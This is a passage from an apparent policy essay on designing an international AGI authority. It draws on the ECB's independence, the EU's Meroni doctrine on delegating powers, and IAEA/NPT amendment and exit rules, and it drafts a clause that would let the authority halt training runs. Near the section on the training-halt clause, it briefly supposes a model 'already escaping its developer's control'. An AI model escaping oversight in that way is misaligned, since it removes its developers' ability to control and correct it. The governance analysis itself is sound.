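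The German central bank, the Bundesbank, also passed this last test, because its independence rested on an ordinary law that a parliamentary majority could change. The ECB's independence, by contrast, is entrenched in the EU treaties. In 1998 Majone thought this was partly justified, since the new bank had to build a reputation quickly, but he also thought the founders could have designed better accountability. Moravcsik agreed, and called the ECB's structure the most important case of the EU departing from national practice without a compelling reason. The EU's two leading defenders thus had reservations about its most insulated institution even before the euro crisis.

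Högenauer and Howarth would add the condition that the public must not care much about the subject. This seems a poor condition, because constitutional courts decide some of the most divisive questions in politics, and few people think they should lose their independence whenever a case attracts public attention. If Follesdal and Hix are right, insulation may also cause low public interest, in which case low interest cannot justify insulation.

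### How the ECB came to fail them

Högenauer and Howarth argue that the ECB's policies from 2010 onwards undermined the usual defence of its independence. They examine whether the bank kept to a clear mandate, avoided visible redistribution, and stayed out of political controversy.

Their evidence on redistribution is the most convincing. Between 2010 and 2012 the bank bought about €220 billion of Greek, Irish, Portuguese, Italian and Spanish government bonds, which made borrowing cheaper for those governments. Later, its very low interest rates hurt German savers, pension funds and small banks. Interest rates always help some people and hurt others, but now the winners and losers noticed that they often lived in different countries.

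The evidence that the bank exceeded its mandate is more mixed. The EU treaties forbid the bank to finance governments, and critics saw the bond purchases as a way around the ban, but the European Court of Justice disagreed. Inflation was well below the bank's target for almost all of the five years from early 2013, so the large purchases that began in 2015 fitted reasonably well with its duty to keep prices stable. The earlier purchases are harder to explain that way, because inflation was above target in 2011 and 2012.

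Controversy over the European Central Bank grew. Two of its senior policymakers, Axel Weber and Jürgen Stark, resigned in 2011 over the bond purchases. Members of the European Parliament sent the bank 149 written questions in their 2009–2014 term and 195 in the first year and a half of the next.

A defender could fairly say that the ECB had no neutral option, because letting Italy's borrowing costs climb would also have created winners and losers. This is a reasonable defence of the bank's decisions, but it weakens the case for its insulation. Governments made the ECB independent on the understanding that monetary policy was mostly technical, and a crisis made it political without any change to the treaty. The same could happen to an AGI authority if its technical rules suddenly determined which country got the most powerful system.

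By 2014 Majone had changed his mind too, and he warned that the EU's democratic deficit could become a "democratic default". One of his examples was the Irish budget of 2011, which a committee of the German parliament discussed before the Irish parliament had seen it. He quoted Scharpf's remark that a country under the euro rescue funds was in a kind of "receivership". But much of his criticism was about the new budget rules, which the Commission and national finance ministers enforced. Those ministers answered to elected governments other than Ireland's. His change of mind is therefore evidence about the power of creditor states as much as about the insulation of central bankers.

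### What trust in the ECB can show

Trust in the ECB fell from a high of 53% in spring 2007, before the financial crisis, to a low of 31% in spring 2014, according to figures Högenauer and Howarth report from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. In spring 2015 distrust still exceeded trust by 10 percentage points. In Germany, 32% trusted the bank and 54% did not, a wider gap than in any other euro area country except Greece, Spain and Cyprus.

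The timing suggests that trust does not simply follow results. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, which helped to calm financial markets. Yet public trust in the bank reached its low almost two years later. Perhaps people judged the bank by their jobs and savings rather than by bond prices, or perhaps they objected to how much power it had used.

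It is unclear from the surveys why trust in the European Central Bank fell. Trust in the European Commission was also low in these years, so some of the fall was probably a reaction to the EU or the recession in general. People with opposite complaints about the bank would also have given the same answer to the survey. German politicians accused it of being too generous to indebted governments, while protesters in Greece and Spain objected to its part in imposing austerity.

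Public opinion of the euro was worsening even before the crisis. According to VoxEU's *Wake-up call for the ECB*, the share of citizens who thought adopting the euro was advantageous fell from 59% in 2002 to 48% in 2006. Inflation in the member countries had never been so low, yet 93% believed the euro had pushed up prices. This is a problem for output legitimacy, because people thought the bank was failing at its main task when it was succeeding.

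High trust would not have shown that the ECB was under democratic control either, because people can trust an institution they have no way of correcting. Moravcsik points out that the public often likes courts and other insulated bodies better than parliaments.

An AGI authority might find it harder to win trust than the ECB did. Majone draws on the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who argued that a new political system has to meet people's expectations for a long time before they regard it as legitimate in its own right. A new authority would lack the public acceptance that lets an old parliament survive a bad decade. Its greatest success would also be hard for people to see, because it would be preventing a disaster.

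### Five decisions for an AGI authority

Whether an AGI authority should be insulated depends on what it decides. The table applies the four conditions to five decisions that appear in some form in existing proposals. It assumes that the treaty lets governments override the authority, so the reversal column shows whether an override would still help.

| Decision | Narrow mandate? | Few winners and losers? | Measurable results? | Reversible? | Verdict |
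|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Pass |
| Setting a training limit | Yes | No | No | Yes | Fail, unless governments set the goal |
| Choosing a model's values | No | No | No | Doubtful | Fail |
| Dividing the profits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for future payments | Fail |
| Cutting off a country | If the treaty defines the offence | No | Partly | Partly | Fail |

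Counting chips is the best candidate for insulation. Companies would bear some cost and might worry about their secrets, but an accurate count favours no country over another, and governments could check the figures against sales records and their own intelligence. The main weakness is that inspectors could count every declared chip correctly and still miss a hidden data centre. Elected control would not help with that, and political pressure on the inspectors could easily make it worse. Counting would no longer be the best candidate if a count that revealed a violation automatically brought a penalty, because the inspectors would then in effect be imposing it.

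**Setting a training limit** involves a choice between values, even though the result is a number. Better engineering would not close the thousandfold gap between the ceiling in the US–China treaty and Forethought's limit for training outside its project, because the treaty is meant to stop the race to superintelligence and Forethought wants a coalition to win it. Experts can estimate how much more dangerous a larger model might be, but they have no special authority on how much danger is worth accepting for faster medical research, or on whether the companies already ahead should keep their lead. Majone himself held that only elected policymakers should resolve such conflicts of values.

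The results are also hard to measure. The ECB's critics could compare published inflation with its target, but no such figure exists for catastrophes avoided. If ten years passed without a disaster, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the limit had prevented one or had been unnecessary.

Governments could keep the political part of the decision and delegate the rest. In British monetary policy, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. Member governments could decide which abilities they want to keep out of AI systems, and the authority could lower the FLOP limit as better methods let developers reach those abilities with less computation. This arrangement would meet the condition about winners and losers much more easily, though it would still be hard to tell whether the authority was doing a good job.

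**Choosing the values that a model is trained to follow** fails the conditions for insulation more completely than any of the other decisions. A widely used AGI would give advice on religion, family, war and politics, so the mandate could hardly be narrow. Testers could check whether the model followed the chosen values, but no test could show that those values were right. Follesdal and Hix's objection is strongest here, because people have barely begun to argue about what such a system should value, and officials could not find the answer in a survey. Reversing the choice might also come too late if people had copied the model or it had already shaped how they thought.

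Moravcsik's point about minorities supports one exception. An insulated body could reasonably enforce a short list of protections, such as a rule that the model must not help a government persecute an ethnic group, because a majority might want to break them. Constitutional courts do something similar when they interpret rights that other people wrote, and the authority could likewise enforce the list without having the power to write it.

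**Dividing the profits** meets three of the conditions for insulation but is still unsuitable for it. The task is narrow, anyone can check the payments, and governments can change the shares next year. But paying Brazil more leaves less for Japan, and no expertise can show who deserves the money. EU governments set the size of the farm and regional funds by unanimous agreement. Forethought's plan similarly writes most of the equity shares into the founding terms, which is the right place to set them, whether or not the shares themselves are fair. An insulated office could then calculate what each country was owed.

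Cutting off a country from chips or AI services is the hardest case. The credibility argument for insulation is strong here, because a threat to punish cheating deters nobody if the cheating country's allies can call it off. But the punishment harms a whole population, most of whom had no part in the offence, and some of the harm may be irreversible even if access returns within months. When the ECB limited emergency lending to Greek banks in June 2015, a week before a referendum on bailout terms, the government had to close the banks.

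The decision is easier to justify if it is split into two steps. Insulated inspectors could establish whether a country had broken the rules, which is mostly a question of fact. Governments would then vote publicly on the penalty and give their reasons. To keep the threat credible, the treaty could impose a modest penalty automatically and require a recorded vote to lift it, much as the German minister could overrule the Cartel Office only publicly. The accused country and its allies would have to lack the votes or veto to block the penalty on their own, and neither the US–China coalition nor a body that relied on the UN Security Council could guarantee that.

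## Legal limits on the powers given to EU agencies under the Meroni doctrine

Since 1958, EU law has made a similar distinction between applying a rule and making the political choice behind it. EU institutions may delegate well-defined tasks to an agency, but not broad policy choices. Lawyers call this the Meroni doctrine, after an Italian steel company that refused to pay a levy on scrap metal.

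### The scrap-metal levy

In the 1950s six countries shared a common market in coal and steel, the European Coal and Steel Community. Its executive, the High Authority, was the forerunner of today's European Commission. Steelmakers needed scrap iron, but it was scarce in the Community, and imported scrap cost more. To stop domestic prices from rising to match, the High Authority made every company that used scrap pay into a fund that evened out the difference.

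The High Authority left the running of the fund to two private-law bodies in Brussels, which decided how much each company owed. Meroni, a pair of medium-sized Italian firms, did not pay, and in October 1956 the High Authority issued two enforceable decisions against it. Meroni asked the Community's Court of Justice to annul them, partly because nobody had properly explained how the Brussels bodies had calculated the sum (Patrin 2021, *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*).

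According to the court file, which Patrin's *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (2021) examines, Meroni also complained that big Italian steelmakers dominated the Brussels bodies and that the levy fell hardest on small firms. If that was right, Meroni's larger competitors were helping to set the levy it paid. Christoph's IAIGO would carry a similar risk, because AI companies would help to govern it.

The High Authority's first defence probably hurt its case. It told the Court that it adopted the Brussels figures "without being able to add anything thereto", and that companies could not directly challenge what the Brussels bodies decided. If so, Meroni could hold nobody responsible. The High Authority later said instead that the two bodies merely applied criteria it had already laid down, but the Court gave this argument little attention. It annulled both decisions in June 1958.

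### The Court's test

The treaty did not mention delegation to outside bodies, but the Court accepted that the High Authority could delegate some powers to such bodies if its tasks required this and it supervised them. Three requirements followed from this.

1. **An institution cannot delegate powers it lacks.** The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions, publish certain data and defend itself in court. It had imposed none of these duties on the Brussels bodies, so they had a freer hand than the High Authority itself.
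2. **The delegation must be express.** Nobody may presume that an institution has passed on a power. As Pelkmans and Simoncini (2014), in *Mellowing Meroni*, summarise the doctrine, there must be an explicit decision to delegate, although the treaty itself need not provide for it.
3. **Only "clearly defined executive powers" may pass.** Courts must be able to check strictly how the body uses them, against objective criteria that the delegating institution has set. The institution may not hand over a "wide margin of discretion" that would let the body make economic policy.

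The last requirement is what people usually mean by the Meroni doctrine. An agency that applies a given formula should reach much the same result as anyone else would, but if it chooses the formula, its choices replace those of the institution, which the Court called "an actual transfer of responsibility". The Court regarded the treaty's division of powers among the institutions as a guarantee for the companies subject to them.

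The High Authority could refuse to approve the Brussels bodies' decisions, but the Court held that this veto was not enough to prevent a transfer of responsibility.

Nobody in the case had argued for a ban on delegating discretion, which the Court, according to Patrin, introduced on its own initiative. Karl Roemer, the Advocate General who advised the Court, would probably have accepted the delegation if companies had been able to challenge the results in court. The difference between Roemer and the judges matters for an AGI authority because a right to appeal its decisions is of little use if the treaty gives judges no standard for reviewing them.

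The Meroni doctrine supports democracy only indirectly. It keeps policy choices with the institutions to which the treaty assigned them, which helps citizens only if they can hold those institutions to account. Voters had not elected the High Authority, the institution that delegated its powers in the Meroni case.

In 1981 the Court added another limit in the Romano case. Mr Romano was entitled to pensions from Belgium and Italy, and the Belgian authorities reduced the Belgian one, relying partly on a calculation method from an administrative commission. The Council had set up this commission to handle social security questions for people who moved between member states. The Court ruled that the method could guide national authorities but not bind them, because the Council could not let such a body adopt acts "having the force of law". Scholten and van Rijsbergen (2014), in *The Limits of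 Agencification in the European Union*, connect this limit to a gap in the treaty, which at the time gave people no way to challenge an agency's decisions in court.

### How the doctrine loosened in practice

Read literally, Meroni and Romano would limit EU agencies to little more than calculation and advice. Yet the number of agencies grew from ten in 2000 to at least 35 in 2014, and several could make binding decisions. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, argues that the doctrine has eroded both in practice and in law.

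In practice, agencies gained influence without formally gaining power. The EU's financial agencies draft technical standards for the Commission to adopt, and the procedure gives it little room to change them. Agencies also publish non-binding guidelines that are hard to ignore, because a national regulator may have to justify departing from them and the agency may name those that don't comply. The aviation industry treats the aviation safety agency's detailed product specifications as binding, although they do not have the force of law.

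This kind of influence can be harder to challenge than an explicit order, because a company cannot ask the EU courts to annul a recommendation. The Court of Justice partly addressed this problem in a 2021 case about European Banking Authority guidelines, when it agreed to review their validity if a national court referred the question. An AGI authority could have the same influence over developers. If it published "voluntary" guidance on safe training and also controlled access to chips, few developers would feel free to refuse.

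### The ESMA judgment

A 2014 court ruling loosened the Meroni limits. The case concerned the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency that supervises financial markets. After the financial crisis, the EU gave ESMA emergency powers over short selling, in which a trader sells shares without owning them and hopes to buy them later at a lower price. ESMA could restrict or ban the practice, and its measures would override those of national regulators.

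The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul these powers. It argued that ESMA had to make choices with large economic consequences on the basis of "highly subjective" factors, contrary to Meroni. It added that a ban covering everyone who traded in a given share was a general rule with the force of law, contrary to Romano. The Court rejected these arguments and two others about treaty articles. Its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to adopt emergency measures* (2014), lists the limits that persuaded it:

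- There had to be a threat to financial markets or to the stability of the EU's financial system, with effects across borders.
- National regulators had to have done nothing, or too little.
- ESMA had to consider whether its measure would deal with the threat or make it much easier to monitor, and whether the harm to markets would be out of proportion to the benefits.
- It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the whole financial system, and notify the national regulators concerned.
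- It had to review each measure at least every three months, so no measure could be permanent.
- The Commission could specify in more detail what counted as a threat.

These limits still leave ESMA a good deal of judgement, because no formula can determine when the damage to a market outweighs the benefit of calming it. The Court tolerated this partly because the work needed specialised expertise and partly because the treaties had changed. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, people have been able to challenge agencies' acts in the EU courts. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* notes that this greatly weakened one argument behind Romano.

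Before the ruling, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen had advised the Court to annul the powers, though his objection was that the EU had used the wrong treaty article. His preferred article would have required all member states to agree. *The European Court of Justice selling us short* calls the judgment disappointing because it was brief and did not fully engage with his arguments. Scholten and van Rijsbergen think the Court was too lenient, and that without clear limits the EU will keep creating agencies and widen its democratic deficit.

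### Who answered for Banco Popular

On 6 June 2017 the ECB announced that Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, was failing or likely to fail. The next day the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, adopted a plan to sell it to Banco Santander for one euro. The Commission approved the plan less than an hour later. The plan reduced the bank's share capital to zero (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Banco Popular*, 2025).

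Shareholders and creditors suspected that the Board had made the real decision and the Commission had rubber-stamped it. In 2022 the EU's General Court allowed them to challenge the Board's plan directly, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling in June 2024. According to the Court's summary of the judgment, the plan had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it. The Commission, not the Board, therefore had to defend it in court.

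The Court held that this arrangement complied with Meroni. The law set criteria for the Board's decisions, and the Commission and the Council could replace the Board's judgement with their own on the points that involved discretion. They had 24 hours to object, and the Board then had eight hours to change the plan in line with their reasons. This gave them much more control than the High Authority's veto gave it in the 1950s.

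An hour is still very little time to judge the sale of a large bank, even though the Commission's observer attended the Board's meetings and had access to all the documents. The General Court also let the Commission rely on the Board's reasons instead of writing its own. Simoncini cites the legal scholar Filipe Brito Bastos, who objects that outsiders then cannot tell whether the Commission used its own judgement or simply validated the Board's.

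Making one institution responsible also does not guarantee a hearing to everyone who loses from a decision. In 2025 the Russian bank Sberbank failed in a challenge to a different resolution. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sberbank of Russia PAO v European Commission and Single Resolution Board* (2025) records that the Board's plan was only preparatory, so it could not be challenged, and that the Commission's endorsement did not concern Sberbank directly.

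### How much discretion agencies need

Simoncini sees two models in these judgments. ESMA may act alone under conditions set by legislation, whereas the Single Resolution Board must share its decisions with the Commission, which is accountable for them. The Court has not explained when each model should apply. She thinks the problem comes from trying to separate political decisions from technical ones, because complex technical assessments can also require value judgements. In her view, agencies should have discretion once legislators have set the priorities and made the policy choices, and legislation should state who is responsible for each step.

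In 2014 Simoncini and the economist Jacques Pelkmans argued that governments had used Meroni as an excuse to deny agencies powers they needed, and that Europe's energy, telecoms and rail markets remained fragmented as a result. They wanted agencies to be able to step in immediately to prevent cross-border harm where separate national regulators could not. But they also wanted to keep the doctrine for essential political choices, so that member states would not lose powers they had never agreed to give up.

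The case for giving EU agencies real powers would apply strongly to an AGI authority, which would be of little use if it had to wait for legislators while a dangerous training run went ahead. Scholten and van Rijsbergen's worry about accountability would apply too. The ESMA case suggests a way to meet both concerns, because ESMA's limits mostly restrict when and why it may act, and it can still act fast.

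### Why a new treaty body would start without this limit

Meroni limits how EU institutions can delegate powers that the treaties gave them. The Court reasoned that the member states had divided those powers, so an institution may not change that division by giving its discretion to another body. States that write a new treaty make the division themselves, so this reasoning would not limit how much discretion they could give an AGI authority.

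The treaties themselves, for example, give the ECB wide discretion over monetary policy, so its founders never had to show that this discretion was a clearly defined executive power. German judges later tested the bank's mandate on other grounds. National constitutions may restrict which powers some governments can give away, but those restrictions differ between countries.

If the founders of an AGI authority wanted a similar rule, they would therefore have to write it into the treaty. The treaty would have to limit both the powers that governments gave the authority and the powers that the authority could pass on. Forethought's project, for instance, would rely on hired AI companies much as the High Authority relied on private bodies. If the members set only loose limits on the AI's values, they would leave the most important choices to those companies.

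Someone would also have to enforce the rule. IAIGO's tribunal could do so, but in the US–China coalition the two governments would decide whether their own delegations were lawful.

Inside the EU, Meroni would still apply if legislators gave an agency power over AI. So far they have given the main powers over general-purpose AI models to the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The AI Office, which does much of the daily work, is a department of the Commission, not a separate agency. The European Parliament can remove the whole Commission through a vote of censure.

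### Redrafting a power to halt training

A treaty clause saying "The authority may halt any training run it judges dangerous" would meet the Meroni requirement that powers be delegated expressly, at least for halting runs, but it would fail the rest of the test. It also would not settle whether the authority may seize chips or delete a model.

A national regulator that stopped a company's work would usually have to give reasons and defend itself in court. The clause imposes neither duty, so the authority would have more freedom than the governments that created it. The clause does not set criteria for "dangerous", which could mean able to help make a biological weapon or likely to put people out of work. The words "it judges" make the authority's own opinion the test, so a tribunal could do little more than ask whether the authority sincerely held that opinion. The clause also sets no time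 limit, so a halt could last indefinitely.

A version modelled on ESMA's limits might read:

1. The authority may order a developer to suspend a training run that exceeds the computing limit in Annex A if the model has reached a danger level in Annex B, as measured by the tests listed there, and the developer lacks the safeguards required at that level.
2. The authority must first warn the national regulator. It may issue the order only if, 24 hours later, the regulator has not acted or its action has not secured those safeguards.
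3. The authority must consult its scientific panel and consider whether a milder measure would be enough.
4. It must give the developer and the host country its reasons and evidence in writing.
5. The order lapses after 30 days. The authority may renew it only by showing that the conditions in paragraph 1 still hold.
6. The developer or the host country may appeal to a tribunal, which may examine the evidence and cancel the order. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it.
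7. Only the member governments may change the annexes, by recorded vote.

This would probably pass the test as the Court applied it to ESMA. The authority still has to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough and whether a milder measure would work, but ESMA's weighing of costs and benefits is at least as open-ended. Governments decide how much danger is acceptable through the annexes. A judge applying the 1958 ruling strictly might object to the discretion in paragraph 3, but removing it would force the authority to halt runs that closer monitoring could have made safe.

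The 30-day limit is shorter than ESMA's three months because idle chips are expensive and a developer could lose its lead over competitors during a long halt.

The main weakness is that the annexes can only cover dangers that somebody has foreseen. If a model showed a new and alarming ability that no listed test measured, the authority would have no power to stop the run. The Banco Popular model could fill this gap with one more paragraph:

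8. For a danger outside Annex B, the authority may propose a suspension to the council of member governments. The suspension takes effect only if the council endorses it within 24 hours and gives its own reasons. The council answers for it before the tribunal.

Requiring the council to give its own reasons meets Brito Bastos's objection, at least formally. But the paragraph would work only if the country hosting the run had no veto in the council. A day's wait would matter little for most large training runs, which last for weeks, but it could be too long if a model were already escaping its developer's control. The treaty could let the authority pause the run during those 24 hours, but this would give it a small amount of the unbounded discretion that Meroni forbids.

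## How hard it is to amend, leave or end a treaty body

Member governments could change the annexes of such a clause by vote, but the clause itself would be part of a treaty, which is much harder to change. Governments that regret giving powers to a treaty body can amend the treaty, withdraw from it, or let it expire if it has an end date. Majone's condition that elected politicians can take power back is met only if at least one of these works in practice.

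### Changing the ECB's mandate

Suppose voters across Europe wanted the ECB to give jobs the same weight as stable prices. According to Lewik's *Ordinary revision procedure, Article 48 TEU*, any national government, the European Parliament or the Commission could propose the change. If a simple majority of the European Council, where heads of government meet, agreed to consider it, a convention of national and European politicians would normally discuss it. The difficult part comes afterwards, because every government would have to agree on the text and all 27 EU members would have to ratify it under their own constitutions, in some cases by referendum. Any member could therefore block the change, including the six that do not use the euro.

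Ordinary legislation, the easier route, can change only the sixteen provisions of the bank's Statute listed in Article 129 of *Union Policies and Internal Actions*. Even for these, the Parliament and the Council can act only after the ECB or the Commission has asked for a change. In 2017 the ECB asked for authority over clearing houses, the firms that guarantee financial trades, because an EU court had ruled that it had none. The Commission wanted different wording, and Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, lists the procedure as lapsed or withdrawn. Although the bank needed the legislators' consent to gain this power, they have no comparable way to remove its main powers.

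The mandate can still change in practice, because the treaty does not define price stability. The ECB chose its own definition, and in 2021 it changed its inflation target from below but close to 2% to 2%. When a goal is vague and the treaty is nearly impossible to amend, the body makes most of the changes.

### Leaving the euro

A country can leave the EU, as Britain did in 2020, but the treaties contain no procedure for leaving only the euro. *Withdrawal and expulsion from the EU and EMU*, a legal paper by Athanassiou that the ECB published in 2009, concluded that a country could not lawfully leave the monetary union and stay in the EU. Irish voters who objected to the ECB could therefore leave its authority only by giving up the single market as well.

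Lawyers looked for a way around this in 2015, when Greece came close to leaving the euro. Duff (2015), in *How to leave the euro more or less legally*, suggested using Article 140, which governs how countries join. Christoph Herrmann replied that this would require a unanimous decision that included the departing country. Duff agreed, but doubted that the other governments would block a country in dire circumstances. He may have been right, but Greece would still have needed the consent of the governments that had lent it money.

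Leaving out an exit clause is sensible because it helps protect banks. If a country could leave at will, people who feared a switch to a weaker currency would move their savings abroad at the first rumour of an exit, and the banks could fail even if the country stayed. But even without an exit clause, Greece could have been driven out. EU Law Analysis' *The law of Grexit* (2015) noted that the ECB could make staying very difficult by ending emergency loans or cutting off access to payment systems, although Greece might have challenged this in court.

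### An IAEA amendment that has waited since 1999

Amendments to the IAEA's Statute can stall for decades, even though its rules make the agency look much easier to reform. No country has a veto over amendments, and once an amendment takes effect it binds every member, including those that opposed it. On 1 October 1999, after two decades of argument over who should sit on the Board of Governors, the General Conference approved an amendment to expand it from 35 seats to 43, but the amendment has still not taken effect.

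An amendment to the IAEA's Statute needs acceptance by two-thirds of the members, usually after a vote in each national parliament. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 of the 120 acceptances needed. The United States, Russia and China are not among the 68. Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026) puts the number at 60 in 2017, so acceptances were arriving at one a year. At that rate, if the threshold stayed at 120, the remaining 52 would take until 2077.

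The number of acceptances the amendment needs rises as the agency gains members. It went from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or about 1.3 a year, which is faster than countries have recently been accepting the amendment. The dates in the IAEA list show that 47 countries had accepted it by August 2007, 49 fewer than required. Another 21 accepted it over the next 18 years, but the shortfall grew to 52, and at these rates the amendment will never take effect.

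Even 52 more acceptances would not bring the amendment into force, because it also requires a list that assigns every member to one of eight geographical areas. The list must be approved by 90% of those voting, first in the Board and then in the Conference. If all 35 Board members voted, four could block it. The original proposal required two-thirds, but the drafters raised the threshold to reassure Arab governments that objected to sharing an area with Israel. The higher threshold helped get the amendment adopted but is now one of the obstacles to its taking effect. Officially, no list exists. When Mayhew asked governments whether there was a draft, some said that even the existence of one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

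The dispute over seats cannot be the whole explanation, because a less contentious amendment has also stalled. In 1999 members agreed to let the agency budget for two years at a time. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article XIV.A of the Statute* (2017) recorded 58 acceptances, and a later IAEA report (2025) recorded 62. At that pace, the 58 still needed would take 116 years. Few governments can have strong objections to two-year budgets, but most have little to gain from taking the change through parliament.

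The procedure has worked before. Amendments adopted in 1961, 1970 and 1984 took effect in 1963, 1973 and around 1990, though each took longer than the one before. The 1999 amendment has been delayed so long that some governments now consider it out of date.

A member unwilling to accept an amendment can leave the IAEA by written notice. The US Congress prepared for this in 1957 with a law, reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), that would end US participation if members adopted an amendment the Senate had formally refused to approve. This gives an elected chamber real influence, because losing American money and intelligence would badly hurt the agency. The same law in a small country would give its legislature little influence.

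### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most countries accept IAEA inspections because of a separate agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which all but five of the parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are, but nobody can veto its departure.

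North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection to investigate undeclared plutonium. It suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and argued that only the one remaining day had to pass. Other governments have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions, but Scher and colleagues point out that these did not stop the programme.

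The notice period is meant to give other countries time to respond, but three months is short when a country can prepare for years while still inside the treaty. A stricter exit clause would not necessarily have helped, because a government can also stop cooperating without leaving. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That September, the IAEA (2025) welcomed Iran's declared willingness to stay in the NPT, but inspectors still had to negotiate their return.

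The NPT, too, was originally set to run for 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely in return for a stronger review process. By doing so, countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to bargain with the nuclear powers, which had promised to pursue disarmament. But a treaty's work can continue after it expires. When the coal and steel treaty behind the Meroni case expired in 2002, after fifty years, the European Community took over its work.

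### Why exit is both a danger and a check

If countries could easily leave an AGI treaty, a government could join, import chips and the machines to make them, and then leave to build the system the treaty forbade. Scher and colleagues worry about this case, so their treaty restricts trade in chip-making equipment even between members.

But when a treaty is nearly impossible to amend, leaving is the only decision about it that a country's voters can still make on their own. Without that option, an election can change little at the authority except who represents the country. The option gives some voters far more influence than others, since the authority could be forced to change course if the United States threatened to leave, but not if Portugal did.

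Part of the difficulty disappears if the treaty lets a country leave the organisation but still obliges it not to build dangerous AI. The country would then be free of the authority's budget, inspectors and future amendments. The remaining obligation would be hard to enforce, though, because the country would no longer accept the authority's power to enforce it.

### Exit and expiry in the AGI proposals

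| Body or treaty | Changing the rules | Leaving | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Ratification by all 27 EU members | Only by leaving the EU | None |
| IAEA | Two-thirds vote, then acceptance by two-thirds of members | Written notice | None |
| NPT | Never amended | Three months' notice | 25 years at first, now none |
| US–China coalition | Agreement of the US and China | 12 months' notice, and loss of AI chips | None |
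| Forethought's project | Two-thirds of vote share | No clause | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |

The US–China treaty copies the NPT's wording on extraordinary events and supreme interests, but makes leaving much harder. During the year of notice, a departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or let inspectors permanently disable them. After that, the remaining members could still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these demands go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties.

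This would leave Brazil with almost no exit. The US and China could amend the treaty without Brazil's consent, whereas an IAEA member that dislikes an amendment can leave and keep its reactors. All parties could attend a review conference every three years, but only the two-member Council could change anything.

The exit clause would be much weaker against the two founders. If the US gave notice, China would be the only other Council member overseeing the removal of American chips, and it is hard to imagine an American government cooperating. The drafters suggest stronger versions, such as letting each country install switches that could permanently shut off the other's clusters, or making chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either would make the exit terms enforceable against a superpower, but would also give a foreign government the means to cripple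 a large part of that superpower's economy, including the permitted uses of AI.

Forethought takes the opposite approach with an interim draft treaty that expires. A definitive agreement is to replace it within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. This follows Intelsat, which also began with interim rules. The expiry is meant to avoid locking in a constitution for the AGI era before anyone knows what that era will be like. On this point the draft is better than the other designs, such as IAIGO, whose periodic reviews would not oblige anyone to agree to anything.

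The deadline has two weaknesses. An expert committee may have to decide when AGI has arrived, and its decision would start the five-year period, so members that benefited from the interim terms would have a reason to want a late date. More seriously, the draft has no provision for what happens if the talks fail. The project would still own the models, half of its computing power would be on American soil, and the US would still hold most of the votes. By then the project might have had superintelligence for several years. The timetable puts the main negotiation after AGI, when America's partners would have far less bargaining power than before it.

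The draft also has no withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a country may not leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, so a German government that wanted to leave would first have to argue that one of these exceptions applied. In practice, leaving might do little harm to a small member that respected the training limit. It would lose its vote and its right to buy advanced chips, but could still qualify for the benefits of a country in good standing.

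### Keeping a promise about a moving technology

Majone's point about credibility favours entrenching a training limit, and Scher and colleagues argue that requiring both founding governments to agree to changes protects their proposed limits from short-term pressure. But under the same rule, neither government could tighten the limits for more than thirty days without the other's agreement.

A fixed compute limit on AI becomes looser in effect every year, because better algorithms allow more capable systems within the same limit. Forethought considers it possible that algorithms will become 100,000 times more efficient within one year if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A model that had needed 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in Forethought's plan, would then need only 10²², the level below which the US–China treaty requires no permission. Even the quickest IAEA amendment took more than a year to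 come into force.

This makes the ECB a misleading model for entrenching numerical limits. Governments could write price stability into a treaty and leave it there because the goal means much the same in 2026 as it did in 1999, whereas a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP could become almost meaningless within a few years. Governments can sensibly entrench an AGI treaty's purpose, right to appeal and voting rules, but the technical limits need a faster amendment procedure.

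The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a lower bar for technical changes than for amendments, as Scher and colleagues note. If its Executive Council recommends a technical change, the change counts as approved unless a member objects within 90 days. A similar rule at the IAEA would probably have brought its two-year budgets into force long ago. But this method also allows a rule to change without any parliament discussing it, so an AGI treaty should use it only for measures that serve a goal the members have already ratified. The treaty should not allow it to be used to raise a limit because governments have become willing to accept more danger.

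A fixed term can supply the remaining democratic check. Governments could commit themselves for ten years, which is long enough to make the commitment useful, without binding the voters of 2060. But the commitment would weaken as the term ran out, because every member would start preparing for the treaty to expire. Members would therefore need to decide on renewal two or three years before the expiry date.

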